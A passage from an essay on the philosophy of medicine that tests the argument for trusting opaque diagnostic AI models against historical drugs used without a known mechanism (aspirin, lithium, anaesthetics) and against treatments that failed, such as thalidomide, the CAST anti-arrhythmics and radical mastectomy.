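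As of the end of 2025, no explanation of how lithium works was generally accepted. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, add effects on the immune system, daily rhythms, telomeres and mitochondria to the older proposed mechanisms, and conclude that lithium's action is still not fully understood. Belmaker observes that each generation of researchers has found that lithium affects the system then in fashion, from neurotransmitters in the 1960s to gene expression in the 1990s. He suggests that lithium may work in several ways at once, or differently in different patients.

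This ignorance causes problems that trials cannot solve. Doctors have no laboratory test that predicts who will respond to lithium, and chemists have no target for designing a safer version. A genetic study of 2,563 patients found one genomic region associated with response, but Belmaker doubts that it explains much of the variation.

### How long each drug went without good evidence

The table sets the start of each modern use beside the first randomised evidence and the discovery of a mechanism.

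| Use | Began | First randomised evidence | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin for pain and fever | 1899 | No earlier than 1948 | 1971 |
| Aspirin to prevent heart attack and stroke | About 1948 | 1974 (inconclusive); 1978 (stroke); 1988 (heart attack) | Effect on platelets in the 1960s; enzyme in 1971–75 |
| Lithium for mania | 1949 | 1954 (partly randomised); 1963 | Unknown |
| Lithium to prevent episodes | About 1951 | 1970 | Unknown |

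Doctors gave aspirin for pain for about half a century before anyone could have tested it in a randomised trial. They used it for the heart and blood vessels for about thirty years before a trial showed a benefit, and for forty before ISIS-2. They used lithium for five years before a partly randomised trial tested it in mania, and for nearly twenty before a sound trial tested it for prevention.

The precedent argument needs a period in which doctors had good evidence that a drug worked but did not know its mechanism, because premise 2 is that the evidence justified the practice. Aspirin's use as a painkiller meets this condition for at most the 23 years between the first randomised trial of any drug and Vane's experiments on its mechanism. Its use as a heart drug never does, because biochemists had explained its effect on platelets before any trial showed that it saved lives. Lithium is the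 better precedent, because psychiatrists have had controlled evidence since 1970 that it prevents mood episodes and still do not know how.

Defenders could reply that the earlier use was also right, and that insisting on trials would have denied patients these drugs. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues similarly that Cade would probably not get permission for his work today, and that the harm of never discovering a drug should be weighed alongside the harm of testing one. This is a fair point about research. Cade's 19 patients were desperately ill and had few alternatives, and he could see within days or weeks whether they were calmer. A doctor in that position can justify trying a treatment on slight evidence.

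This does not justify adopting a treatment routinely on slight evidence, as Craven did when he put thousands of people on daily aspirin. Most of his patients would not have had a heart attack anyway, so neither he nor they could tell whether the aspirin was working. He happened to be right about people at high risk. In the ASPREE trial, however, daily aspirin increased bleeding in healthy older people and did not extend their years free of disability.

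Doctors have tolerated both missing mechanisms and missing evidence, but only the first kind of tolerance supports the precedent argument. Aspirin's early decades are a poor precedent for an opaque diagnostic model, because doctors then lacked the evidence that premise 2 relies on. Lithium since 1970 is a fairer comparison, but it sets a higher standard, because psychiatrists have randomised trials of its effects on patients and a blood test that shows when the dose is becoming dangerous.

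## General anaesthetics: unexplained drugs given under continuous monitoring

Unlike aspirin and lithium, general anaesthetics had convincing evidence of benefit almost from their first use. On 16 October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether vapour to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon operated on the patient's neck tumour. Until then, surgery had meant severe pain for almost everyone, so the benefit of ether was clear without a control group. Surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year.

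Premise 2 of the precedent argument requires evidence of both benefit and harm. Doctors had evidence of benefit within minutes of giving an anaesthetic, but evidence of harm took much longer because deaths were uncommon, sudden and hard to interpret.

### Chloroform and the death of Hannah Greener

In November 1847 the Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson introduced chloroform as an alternative to ether. It was stronger, and Simpson recommended giving it on a handkerchief, without any apparatus. John Snow, a leading anaesthetist of the day, wrote in *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform* (1849) that it had almost replaced ether in Europe by early 1849.

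Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old living near Newcastle, needed a toenail removed. On 28 January 1848 her doctor put about a teaspoonful of chloroform on a cloth and held it over her mouth and nose. After half a minute her arm was rigid and she seemed insensible, so the operation began. She kicked, her lips turned white, and two minutes later she was dead.

Simpson thought she had fainted and then choked on the brandy her attendants gave her. Sir John Fife blamed her congested lungs. Snow blamed an overdose, because the air under the cloth probably contained 10 or 15% chloroform vapour when it should have contained about 5%.

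Snow had measured how much chloroform it took to affect animals and used the results to estimate doses for people. In modern units, he put the amount in an adult's blood at about 1.1 millilitres during ordinary surgery and 1.4 in complete insensibility, and thought that about 2.1 would stop the heart. A patient breathing concentrated vapour could have another 0.7 millilitres in the lungs and would go on absorbing it after the doctor removed the cloth, which would be enough to take a completely insensible patient from 1.4 to 2.1. In *The fatal chloroform case at Newcastle*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Snow said he had warned of this delayed effect before Greener died.

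He showed that dilution mattered in an experiment with two small birds. He put one in a jar containing 100 cubic inches of air and 12 grains of chloroform, and it died in half a minute. He put the other in a jar six times as large with the same amount of chloroform. This bird became insensible after about two minutes and recovered when he took it out.

Many doctors went on using handkerchiefs. Erichsen, in *Abstract of a Clinical Lecture on Death from Chloroform* (1872), complained that the profession treated an occasional death as "a sort of necessary price" for anaesthesia. He had seen only one such death in 25 years at his London hospital. A doctor with that much experience could know that chloroform prevented pain and still have almost no evidence of how it killed.

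### Heart or breathing

Doctors argued for more than sixty years over whether chloroform stopped the heart directly or stopped the breathing first, so that the heart failed from lack of oxygen. The answer determined what an anaesthetist should watch. *History of chloroform anesthesia* reports many British commissions on chloroform between 1864 and 1910, none of which settled the matter.

The best known of them worked in India, where the government of the Nizam of Hyderabad sponsored experiments on dogs and monkeys. In 1890 the second Hyderabad Chloroform Commission reported that chloroform affected breathing, not the heart. *The Lancet* printed the report but declined to endorse its conclusions, and the physiologist Leonard Hill later attacked them as a "pernicious and dangerous doctrine", according to *The Causes and Treatment of Chloroform Syncope* (1897). The Melbourne anaesthetist Edward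 Embley found a flaw in the method. The commission had generally put its dogs under in a box before starting to record, according to *Chloroform Administration* (1902), so it had no measurements from the first minutes of anaesthesia, when many of the sudden deaths in patients occurred.

In 1911 the London anaesthetist Goodman Levy showed that chloroform could cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. He found this in cats only under light anaesthesia, and he could bring it on by injecting a little adrenaline. Levy (1922), in *Chloroform Anesthesia*, re-examined 98 reports of patients who had died and judged that 87% of the deaths could not have been overdoses. In 62%, the patient showed clear signs of being only lightly anaesthetized.

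Greener's death fits Levy's account well. She kicked when the operation began, so she was not deeply anaesthetised, and Levy listed a painful stimulus under light anaesthesia as a trigger. *Anesthesia*, an 1852 list of early deaths, says she had been very frightened, and fear releases adrenaline. But nobody recorded her heartbeat, and the title of a 2002 article in *Anesthesiology* still calls her death *An unexplained death*.

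The dispute shows that monitoring depends on some knowledge of how a drug does harm. A doctor who accepted the Hyderabad report would have watched mainly the patient's breathing. In Levy's account, the only warning is a brief irregularity in the pulse, and the patient may go on gasping after the heart has stopped. Embley's advice to put patients under slowly, with vapour below 1%, may have prolonged the stage of light anaesthesia that Levy found dangerous.

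Close observation also protects patients only from harms that develop slowly enough for doctors to reverse. Levy and a colleague gave 19 cats drastic overdoses, waited at least half a minute after the last breath, and revived 16 of them with artificial respiration. Doctors of the time could seldom do anything about fibrillation, but they still used chloroform widely until the 1950s.

### From olive oil to receptors

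The search for a mechanism began around 1900, when Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. For gases, the pressure required multiplied by the solubility in oil is roughly constant. Halothane prevents half of patients from moving at a surgical cut when its pressure is about 0.0075 atmospheres. Its concentration in oil is about 224 times its concentration in the gas above the oil, so the product is 1.7. Nitrous oxide needs a pressure of about 1.04 atmospheres for the same effect, but its concentration in oil is only 1.4 times that in the gas, so the product is 1.5. Halothane is nearly 140 times as potent as nitrous oxide, yet the two products are almost the same.

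Nerve cells have membranes made largely of fatty molecules called lipids, so researchers inferred that anaesthetics dissolve in the membrane and disturb it, for example by making it more fluid, until the cell stops working properly. This lipid theory explained why such different chemicals had the same effect, since they only needed to dissolve in fat.

Experiments gradually weakened the theory. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* notes that most experiments that showed changes in membranes used far more anaesthetic than a patient receives. *Inhaled Anesthetics*, a 2024 review, notes that some substances dissolve well in fat but do not anaesthetize. Some anaesthetics also come in mirror-image forms that should dissolve equally well in fat, but one form can act more strongly on nerve-cell receptors than the other. This difference is smaller in living animals than in the laboratory.

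Nicholas Franks and William Lieb tested whether the Meyer–Overton correlation required lipids. They used luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, in a pure, dissolved form with no membrane. Its activity can be measured from the light it gives off. *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984) reports how much of each anaesthetic was needed to halve that activity. The amounts were essentially the same as those that anaesthetize animals, for substances whose potencies ranged over a factor of 100,000.

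The luciferase experiment showed that a protein with an oily pocket could produce the same correlation as a membrane, which removed the main reason for believing the lipid theory. It did not identify where anaesthetics act, because luciferase has nothing to do with human consciousness. Ten years later, Franks and Lieb (1994) concluded in *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia* that anaesthetics act directly on proteins. They thought the main targets were ligand-gated ion channels, pores in the cell membrane that open when a chemical messenger binds to them.

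Some general anaesthetics act on the GABA-A receptor. When the messenger GABA binds to this receptor, chloride ions flow into the nerve cell and make it less likely to fire. Propofol, a widely used injected anaesthetic, strengthens this effect. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and her colleagues reported that mice with a single altered amino acid in the receptor were much less sensitive to propofol, which is good evidence that the receptor matters to the drug's effect in living animals. Ketamine works mainly by blocking a different receptor, the NMDA receptor, which normally excites nerve cells.

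### Why consciousness goes

Propofol's action on the GABA-A receptor explains why a nerve cell fires less, but not why the patient loses consciousness. Most of the steps in between are still unknown. Researchers would need to know which cells matter, how quietening them changes the activity of the whole brain, and why consciousness depends on that activity.

*Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a 2025 review, says it is not clear which targets are most important for clinical anaesthesia. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) defends a minority view that inhaled anaesthetics act mainly on microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. It argues that the Meyer–Overton correlation would be surprising if the drugs had many unrelated targets. But the correlation cannot settle the question, because many different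 proteins could have similar oily pockets.

Most recent work looks at circuits of nerve cells. *Windows to Consciousness* (2025) examines how drugs with different structures and targets can produce similar states of unconsciousness. One proposed explanation is that they all disrupt communication across the brain. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* (2026) reports weaker coordination under anaesthesia between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. But ketamine can leave much of the brain active, so a single explanation may not fit every anaesthetic.

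Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, warns that nerve cells may go on firing and responding to sensations during anaesthesia, and that a patient who does not respond and later remembers nothing may still have had experiences. An anaesthetist can see that a patient is unresponsive, which is usually enough to justify going ahead with surgery, but has to infer that the patient is unconscious. Drugs that paralyse the muscles can also hide the movements of a patient who is waking.

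### Malignant hyperthermia

Doctors also could not foresee the danger that anaesthetics posed to people with a rare muscle disorder. In 1960 Michael Denborough, a physician in Melbourne, described a young man with a broken leg who was more worried about the anaesthetic than the injury, because ten of his relatives had died after receiving ether. His doctors gave him halothane instead. He became dangerously hot, but survived after they stopped the anaesthetic and cooled him.

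The condition is now called malignant hyperthermia. In most cases the patient has inherited a defect in RyR1, a channel that releases calcium inside muscle cells to make them contract. Inhaled anaesthetics such as halothane, or the muscle relaxant succinylcholine, can make the defective channel release far too much calcium. The muscles then contract continuously, using up their energy and oxygen and producing heat, carbon dioxide and acid. As muscle cells break down, they leak potassium, which can stop the heart. *Critical Role of Intracellular RyR1 Calcium Release Channels in Skeletal Muscle Function* reports body temperatures of up to 43°C and a death rate of about 90% in untreated episodes.

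Doctors had little chance of discovering this from ordinary experience. *Intravenous dantrolene in hypermetabolic syndromes* puts the frequency between one in 5,000 and one in 100,000 general anaesthetics. At one in 50,000, a trial of 20,000 patients would have about a two-in-three chance of including no cases. *Turn Up the Heat* notes that susceptible people do not react every time, so an uneventful operation does not rule out susceptibility. Denborough's patient stood out because of his family history.

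Once researchers had traced the disorder to muscle, they could test for it. In the contracture test, a surgeon removes a small piece of muscle, and a laboratory exposes it to caffeine and halothane to see whether it contracts abnormally. Doctors can then avoid the triggering drugs in people who test positive. Because the test requires surgery and few hospitals offer it, doctors mostly use it for people with a suspicious personal or family history. Genetic testing is easier but less conclusive. *Atypical symptoms of malignant hyperthermia* reports that researchers have found more than 400 variants of the RyR1 gene but confirmed only a few dozen as causes.

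The antidote is dantrolene, which reduces the release of calcium in muscle. Chemists had developed it to treat muscle spasticity. In 1975 Gaisford Harrison, an anaesthetist in Cape Town, showed that it could save pigs with a similar inherited disorder, and the FDA approved an injectable form for patients in 1979. Death rates fell from 70–80% to below 10%, though earlier recognition and better monitoring probably also helped.

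Geneticists did not link the disorder to RyR1, the main defective gene, until 1990. Doctors had an effective antidote eleven years earlier because they already knew that the problem involved calcium in muscle, and this partial understanding was enough to save lives. The harm arose separately from the anaesthetic's effect on the brain, so a complete theory of consciousness would not have revealed its mechanism. Defenders of the precedent argument can fairly say that ignorance of how anaesthetics work did not kill these patients. But the case also shows that a drug can have good evidence of benefit and still kill patients with an inherited susceptibility that nobody has noticed.

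### Watching the patient

Fast feedback lets anaesthetists manage much of the risk of using drugs that nobody fully understands. They can see within minutes whether a patient has stopped responding, and they can adjust an inhaled anaesthetic breath by breath. They also measure whether the patient is getting enough oxygen and whether the heart is pumping properly. These measurements can reveal danger even when nobody can explain its cause.

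For most of the period since 1846, anaesthetists relied mainly on their own senses. Until the 1960s, monitoring consisted of a blood-pressure cuff, an electrocardiogram, a stethoscope and the anaesthetist's vigilance, according to Islam and Auerbach in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted mandatory monitoring standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists followed with national ones in 1986. The society's standards require a qualified person to stay in the room throughout and to check the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature continually. Two devices became especially important. The pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. The capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath and can give an early warning of malignant hyperthermia.

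Anaesthesia became much safer over the same decades, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. Between 1948 and 1952, Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied 599,500 surgical patients at ten American hospitals and found 64 anaesthesia-related deaths per 100,000, or about one in 1,560. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine claimed that the rate had fallen from two in 10,000 in the 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000.

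Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, doubted that claim. Among the 23 anaesthesia-related death rates in his review, the lowest was about one in 86,000. The only figure near one in 200,000 came from a study of relatively healthy patients that counted only deaths caused solely by anaesthesia. In his own data from two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999, errors by anaesthesia staff contributed to 14 deaths in 184,472 anaesthetics, or about one in 13,000. That is roughly an eighth of Beecher and Todd's rate, but the studies defined an anaesthetic death differently, so the comparison is approximate.

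The contribution of monitoring is even less certain. Islam and Auerbach report that the Harvard hospitals had 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in over a million operations from 1976 to 1988. Only one occurred after the new standards, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also cite estimates that American deaths from general anaesthesia fell by half from about 5,000 a year between the 1970s and the 1980s. The lower estimate dates from 1985, before the national standards. Safer drugs and better training were also improving anaesthesia during this period.

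A randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no difference in deaths or complications, although staff using oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen. This is weak evidence against oximetry, because the trial was far too small to measure its effect on anaesthetic deaths. If anaesthesia contributes to one death in 10,000 operations and oximetry halves that rate, a trial would need about 940,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials can detect effects on more common problems. *Capnography monitoring reduces incidence of hypoxia in older patients undergoing gastrointestinal endoscopy* (2025) found that low oxygen occurred in 12% of sedated patients with capnography and 19% without it. Severe cases were also rarer with capnography, at 1% compared with 2%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

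Anaesthetists adopted continuous monitoring, much as surgeons had adopted ether, because its value seemed obvious. The evidence that it detects danger early is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many lives it saves.

Some hospitals give anaesthetics without much of this equipment. *Practice of standard monitoring during anaesthesia in hospitals of North Kivu* surveyed 40 health facilities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All gave general anaesthetics, but more than half never used a pulse oximeter, and none used a capnograph. Doctors there may still be right to operate, since a patient could die without urgent surgery. How much monitoring an unexplained drug needs depends partly on what would happen to the patient without it.

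### Fast feedback on a diagnostic model

Doctors who use opaque diagnostic models usually lack the fast feedback that anaesthetists rely on. They see a model's output at once, but it may take months to establish whether the output was right, and they may never find out about some of the mistakes. If a model clears a patient who has an early cancer, the patient goes home with no immediate sign of the error.

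A model is easier to control than an anaesthetic in one respect, because a doctor can disregard its output before it affects the patient, while an anaesthetist cannot take back an injection. But the doctor needs some reason to think that a particular output is wrong. An anaesthetist who sees the patient's oxygen falling has a reason to intervene, even without knowing how the drug works.

Hospitals can require a doctor to review every output from a diagnostic model, much as the American standards require a qualified person to stay in the operating room. Review works well when the doctor can check the diagnosis independently, for example by examining the retinal photograph herself, but less well when the model detects something that specialists cannot see. Those are also the cases where a more accurate model would be most useful. A biopsy or other confirmatory test can provide an independent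 check, but doctors seldom order one for patients whom the model has cleared.

Models that predict an event within minutes or hours come closer to the anaesthetic case. If a model predicts during surgery that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop, the staff will soon see whether it does, unless they respond by giving a drug that raises blood pressure. If the pressure then stays normal, they cannot tell whether they prevented a drop or reacted to a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this problem by first running the model with its predictions hidden from staff and comparing the predictions with what happens to the patients.

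False alarms would still be a concern once staff could see the warnings. In an intensive-care study that Islam and Auerbach cite, a monitor alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72% of alarms led to no change in treatment. Staff who hear that many unnecessary alarms may respond more slowly to the ones that matter.

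## Whether evidence of benefit was enough: treatments that failed

Defenders of the precedent argument cite aspirin, lithium and general anaesthetics because those treatments turned out well. But choosing precedents this way hides the failures. Suppose doctors adopted 100 unexplained treatments because patients seemed to improve on them, but only 20 worked, and later doctors dropped the other 80. A philosopher surveying current practice would find 20 unexplained treatments that all work, just as he would if doctors had adopted only those 20.

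According to Premise 2, evidence of benefit and harm was enough to justify using these treatments, even though no one knew how they worked. The treatments that lasted are not enough to test this premise, because doctors may have adopted them either on good evidence or by luck. A fair test must also include treatments that looked just as good at the time but later failed.

Doctors bled their patients for over two thousand years and saw many of them recover. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published a count of 77 patients with pneumonia. Of the 41 first bled within four days of falling ill, 18 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25%). The comparison is biased against early bleeding, because everyone in the later group had already survived four days. Still, doctors who believed that prompt bleeding saved lives would have expected far fewer deaths among the patients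 bled early.

Critics can pick examples such as bloodletting as selectively as defenders pick theirs. Vinay Prasad and his colleagues instead reviewed ten years of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, from 2001 to 2010, and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice proved no better than what it had replaced, or worse, while 138 (38%) supported it. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so the failure rate across medicine is probably lower. Many of the failed practices had plausible explanations, so the count shows how often doctors go wrong on weak evidence, whether or not they think they know the mechanism.

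### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It worked, and doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. People in many of those countries could buy it without a prescription, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*.

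There was little evidence that thalidomide was safe. *Thalidomide-Revisited* notes that researchers had confirmed its safety only in rodents. Grünenthal maintains that its tests met the standards of the time, and Vargesson says people still dispute exactly what those tests were. Nobody had systematically compared the babies of women who took the drug with those of women who did not.

Thalidomide harms an embryo only between about the 20th and the 36th day after fertilization, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. A doctor who prescribed it for insomnia would mostly have seen patients who slept well without obvious harm. But many of the babies exposed in those two weeks had hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk, and others had malformed ears, eyes, hearts or kidneys. The drug damaged more than 10,000 children, though the true number is unknown, partly because many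 affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage. Vargesson puts infant mortality among the severely affected as high as 40%.

In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently identified thalidomide as the cause of severe abnormalities in newborns. McBride reported them in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy, while about 1.5% of all babies had some abnormality. If his figures were typical, a study comparing 50 pregnant women who took thalidomide with 50 who did not would have had about a four-in-five chance of revealing the danger, without anyone needing to know how the drug worked.

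The one warning had come from adults who took thalidomide, some of whom developed nerve damage that caused numbness and pain in their hands and feet. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician reviewing the application to sell the drug in the United States, learned of these cases and worried about what it might do to a fetus. She withheld approval despite pressure from the manufacturer. She had no trial or mechanism showing that the drug would harm a fetus, but the nerve damage in adults made such harm more likely.

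Thalidomide refutes the loose version of premise 2, that it is enough if patients benefit and few complain. It doesn't refute the claim that good evidence of benefit and harm is enough, because doctors had no good evidence about harm in pregnancy.

### The discovery of cereblon

In 2010 Takumi Ito and his colleagues in Japan identified cereblon, a protein that thalidomide binds to. As *Structural Dynamics of the Cereblon Ligand Binding Domain* explains, cereblon belongs to a complex that tags other proteins, and thalidomide alters its activity. The cell then destroys some proteins it would normally keep.

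Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, searched for the proteins whose loss causes the birth defects. They treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide or one of two close relatives and measured about 10,000 proteins after five hours. Only SALL4, which helps control limb development, fell substantially with all three drugs. People born with one defective copy of its gene may have missing thumbs, shortened arms and defects of the ears, eyes and heart, and doctors have mistaken some of them for people harmed by thalidomide.

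The finding may also explain why the rodent tests were misleading. Thalidomide causes SALL4 to be broken down in humans, other primates and rabbits, but not in rodents. SALL4 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Donovan and colleagues found that the drug doesn't have this effect in fish either, yet Vargesson lists zebrafish among the animals it damages.

A rule against selling any drug before its mechanism was known would have prevented the thalidomide disaster, but it would also have denied patients ether, aspirin and lithium. Biologists had no realistic way of finding thalidomide's mechanism in 1957, because they had not yet discovered the system by which cells tag proteins for destruction.

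Doctors later found good uses for thalidomide before anyone knew how it worked. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* records that the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006. By then researchers had tested it in controlled trials and doctors knew that pregnant women must not take it, so they could prescribe it responsibly under programmes that check for pregnancy. These precautions work only if patients and clinics follow them. In Brazil, where some leprosy patients have shared their tablets with others, thalidomide has again caused birth defects.

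### The CAST trial

Other treatments failed even though doctors thought they knew how the treatments worked. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, often from ventricular fibrillation. By the 1980s cardiologists had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they expected this to prevent the sudden deaths. They could check on a heart recording that a drug was suppressing the beats.

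The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators recruited 2,309 people who had had a heart attack and were having at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and tried the drugs on them. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 people (75%). The investigators then randomised only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, which favoured the theory by excluding everyone whose extra beats had not been suppressed.

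After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Nonfatal problems, including fainting and heart failure, were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. A cardiologist with 50 such patients could expect about two deaths in ten months without the drugs and four with them, and would probably have blamed heart disease for all four. The investigators still could not explain the extra deaths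 when they published the final results.

The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, and changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

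*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) cites an estimate that anti-arrhythmic drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About 47,000 Americans died in action there. At CAST's rate of extra deaths, about 800,000 people would have to take the drugs for a year to cause that many deaths, so the estimate may be too high even if it counts only American war deaths. But the drugs clearly did serious harm, and doctors prescribed them more confidently because the explanation was so plausible.

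### Radical mastectomy

The American surgeon William Halsted developed radical mastectomy in the late nineteenth century, removing the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He believed that breast cancer spread outward from the tumour in an orderly way, and that a wide enough operation could therefore remove all of it. In 1894 he reported that the cancer had come back at the site of the operation in only 3 of 50 patients, while some leading European surgeons had seen this in more than half of theirs. But he had no control group, and a low rate of recurrence at the site did not show that his patients lived longer.

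In 1971 Bernard Fisher and his colleagues in the United States began a randomised trial that eventually included 1,665 women. Among the 1,079 whose lymph nodes felt normal, some had a radical mastectomy and others had only the breast removed, with or without radiotherapy. Pathologists found cancer in the nodes of about 40% of the women who had the radical operation. Because the operations were assigned at random, about the same proportion of the women who had only the breast removed must have kept cancerous nodes. If Halsted was right, those women should have died sooner. After 25 years, the investigators found no significant difference in survival.

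Umberto Veronesi's group in Milan compared radical mastectomy with removing only part of the breast, followed by radiotherapy, in 701 women with small tumours. Twenty years later, 41% of the women who had the radical operation had died, compared with 42% of those who had the smaller one. Cancer had come back in the treated breast in 30 women after the smaller operation, and at the site of surgery in 8 after the radical one.

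London calls the theory behind radical mastectomy false, but part of it was true, since the wider operation did reduce recurrence at the site. Surgeons wrongly assumed that this would save lives. Cardiologists made a similar mistake with encainide and flecainide, which did suppress extra heartbeats. In both cases doctors confirmed one step of the mechanism and assumed the rest, and only a trial that counted deaths revealed the error.

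These two cases support the precedent argument because, in each, good evidence about outcomes corrected a convincing explanation. Blackman and Veerapen similarly warn that an AI model can produce a seemingly rational explanation for an incorrect result.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Trials can correct a false theory, but some philosophers doubt that trials alone can establish a causal claim. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that causal claims in medicine rest on evidence of mechanisms as well as of correlations. Darby and Williamson, in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, say more exactly that establishing that C causes E *normally* requires evidence both that C makes a difference to E and that a mechanism links them. Evidence of a mechanism is needed because two things can be correlated through chance,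 bias or a common cause. For example, places with more storks may have more births even though storks do not cause births.

Howick, a defender of evidence-based medicine, replies that well-controlled comparative studies are often enough. He points out that waiting for a mechanism has cost lives. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among the mothers fell from 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his findings, arguably because germ theory, which would explain them, was not yet available.

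Howick also cites aspirin as a treatment that doctors accepted on comparative studies alone. The use of lithium since 1970 is a better example, because doctors first relied on aspirin without controlled trials.

In correspondence that Howick quotes, Williamson answered that the thesis requires evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, which a randomised trial can provide, and that doctors do not have to know what the mechanism is. Howick objects that this makes the requirement empty or circular, because if a trial can show both that a treatment makes a difference and that there must be some mechanism, the second condition adds nothing to the first.

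Much of the dispute therefore depends on how strictly one reads the thesis. If it requires researchers to identify the mechanism, then doctors still haven't established that lithium prevents mood episodes, which is hard to believe after the 1970 discontinuation trial. If it requires only good reason to think that some mechanism exists, lithium meets the requirement, and the thesis is compatible with premise 2.

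In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend the current version of Evidential Pluralism, under which reviewers should examine studies of mechanism alongside comparative trials. They argue that the two kinds of study tend to have different biases, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between several studies of one kind. They also set a higher threshold for calling a treatment effective, requiring reviewers to be confident that further research will not significantly weaken the conclusion.

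Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) is a difficult case for this view. Several studies found that women who took it had less heart disease, and researchers had a proposed mechanism, in which oestrogen lowered blood lipids, widened blood vessels and reduced clotting. In 2002 a randomised trial of 16,608 women reported more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancers among those given oestrogen and progestin than among those given placebo. Howick notes that in the earlier studies, women who did not take HRT were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones could hardly explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. The earlier studies and the proposed mechanism agreed, but both were misleading. Jones and colleagues could reply that neither was good enough to establish that HRT prevented heart disease, but it took a randomised trial to show this.

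Critics also worry that giving weight to mechanisms will help drug companies. Jones and colleagues report that Howick later argued such a policy would have supported approving the anti-arrhythmic drugs because they suppressed extra beats. This objection does not fit Russo and Williamson's thesis as stated, which requires evidence that a treatment makes a difference as well as evidence of a mechanism. Before CAST, no one had shown that the drugs reduced deaths. The practical worry is more serious. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, largely on mechanistic evidence that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. The manufacturer later abandoned the drug. The philosopher Alex Broadbent, whom Jones and colleagues also quote, calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for inferring causes.

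### What mechanisms add to a trial

Howick discusses a trial that seems to support Russo and Williamson. In July 2000 the Israeli physician Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and someone then prayed for the recovery of one group. That group's fevers and hospital stays had been shorter, and the differences were statistically significant. Almost nobody believes that the prayers worked, because they came years after the patients had left hospital.

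Howick thinks we can reject the trial's result without appealing to mechanisms. The differences were tiny, and researchers who measure many outcomes are likely to find a few differences by chance. These are good criticisms, but reviewers might not have looked so hard for flaws if the treatment had been an antibiotic. Howick also accepts that we could weigh the trial against everything else we know, including what kinds of mechanism are possible.

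The value of knowing how a drug works depends on how many unlikely treatments researchers test. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, of which only 10 work, in trials that detect a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly favour a useless one 2.5% of the time. The trials will correctly identify 8 drugs and wrongly favour about 25, so only about a quarter of the apparent successes are real. If studies of mechanism let researchers choose 1,000 drugs of which 200 work, the same trials will find 160 real successes and 20 false ones. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the disappointing search for COVID-19 treatments among existing drugs to this kind of problem, in which researchers run too many tests on weak mechanistic evidence.

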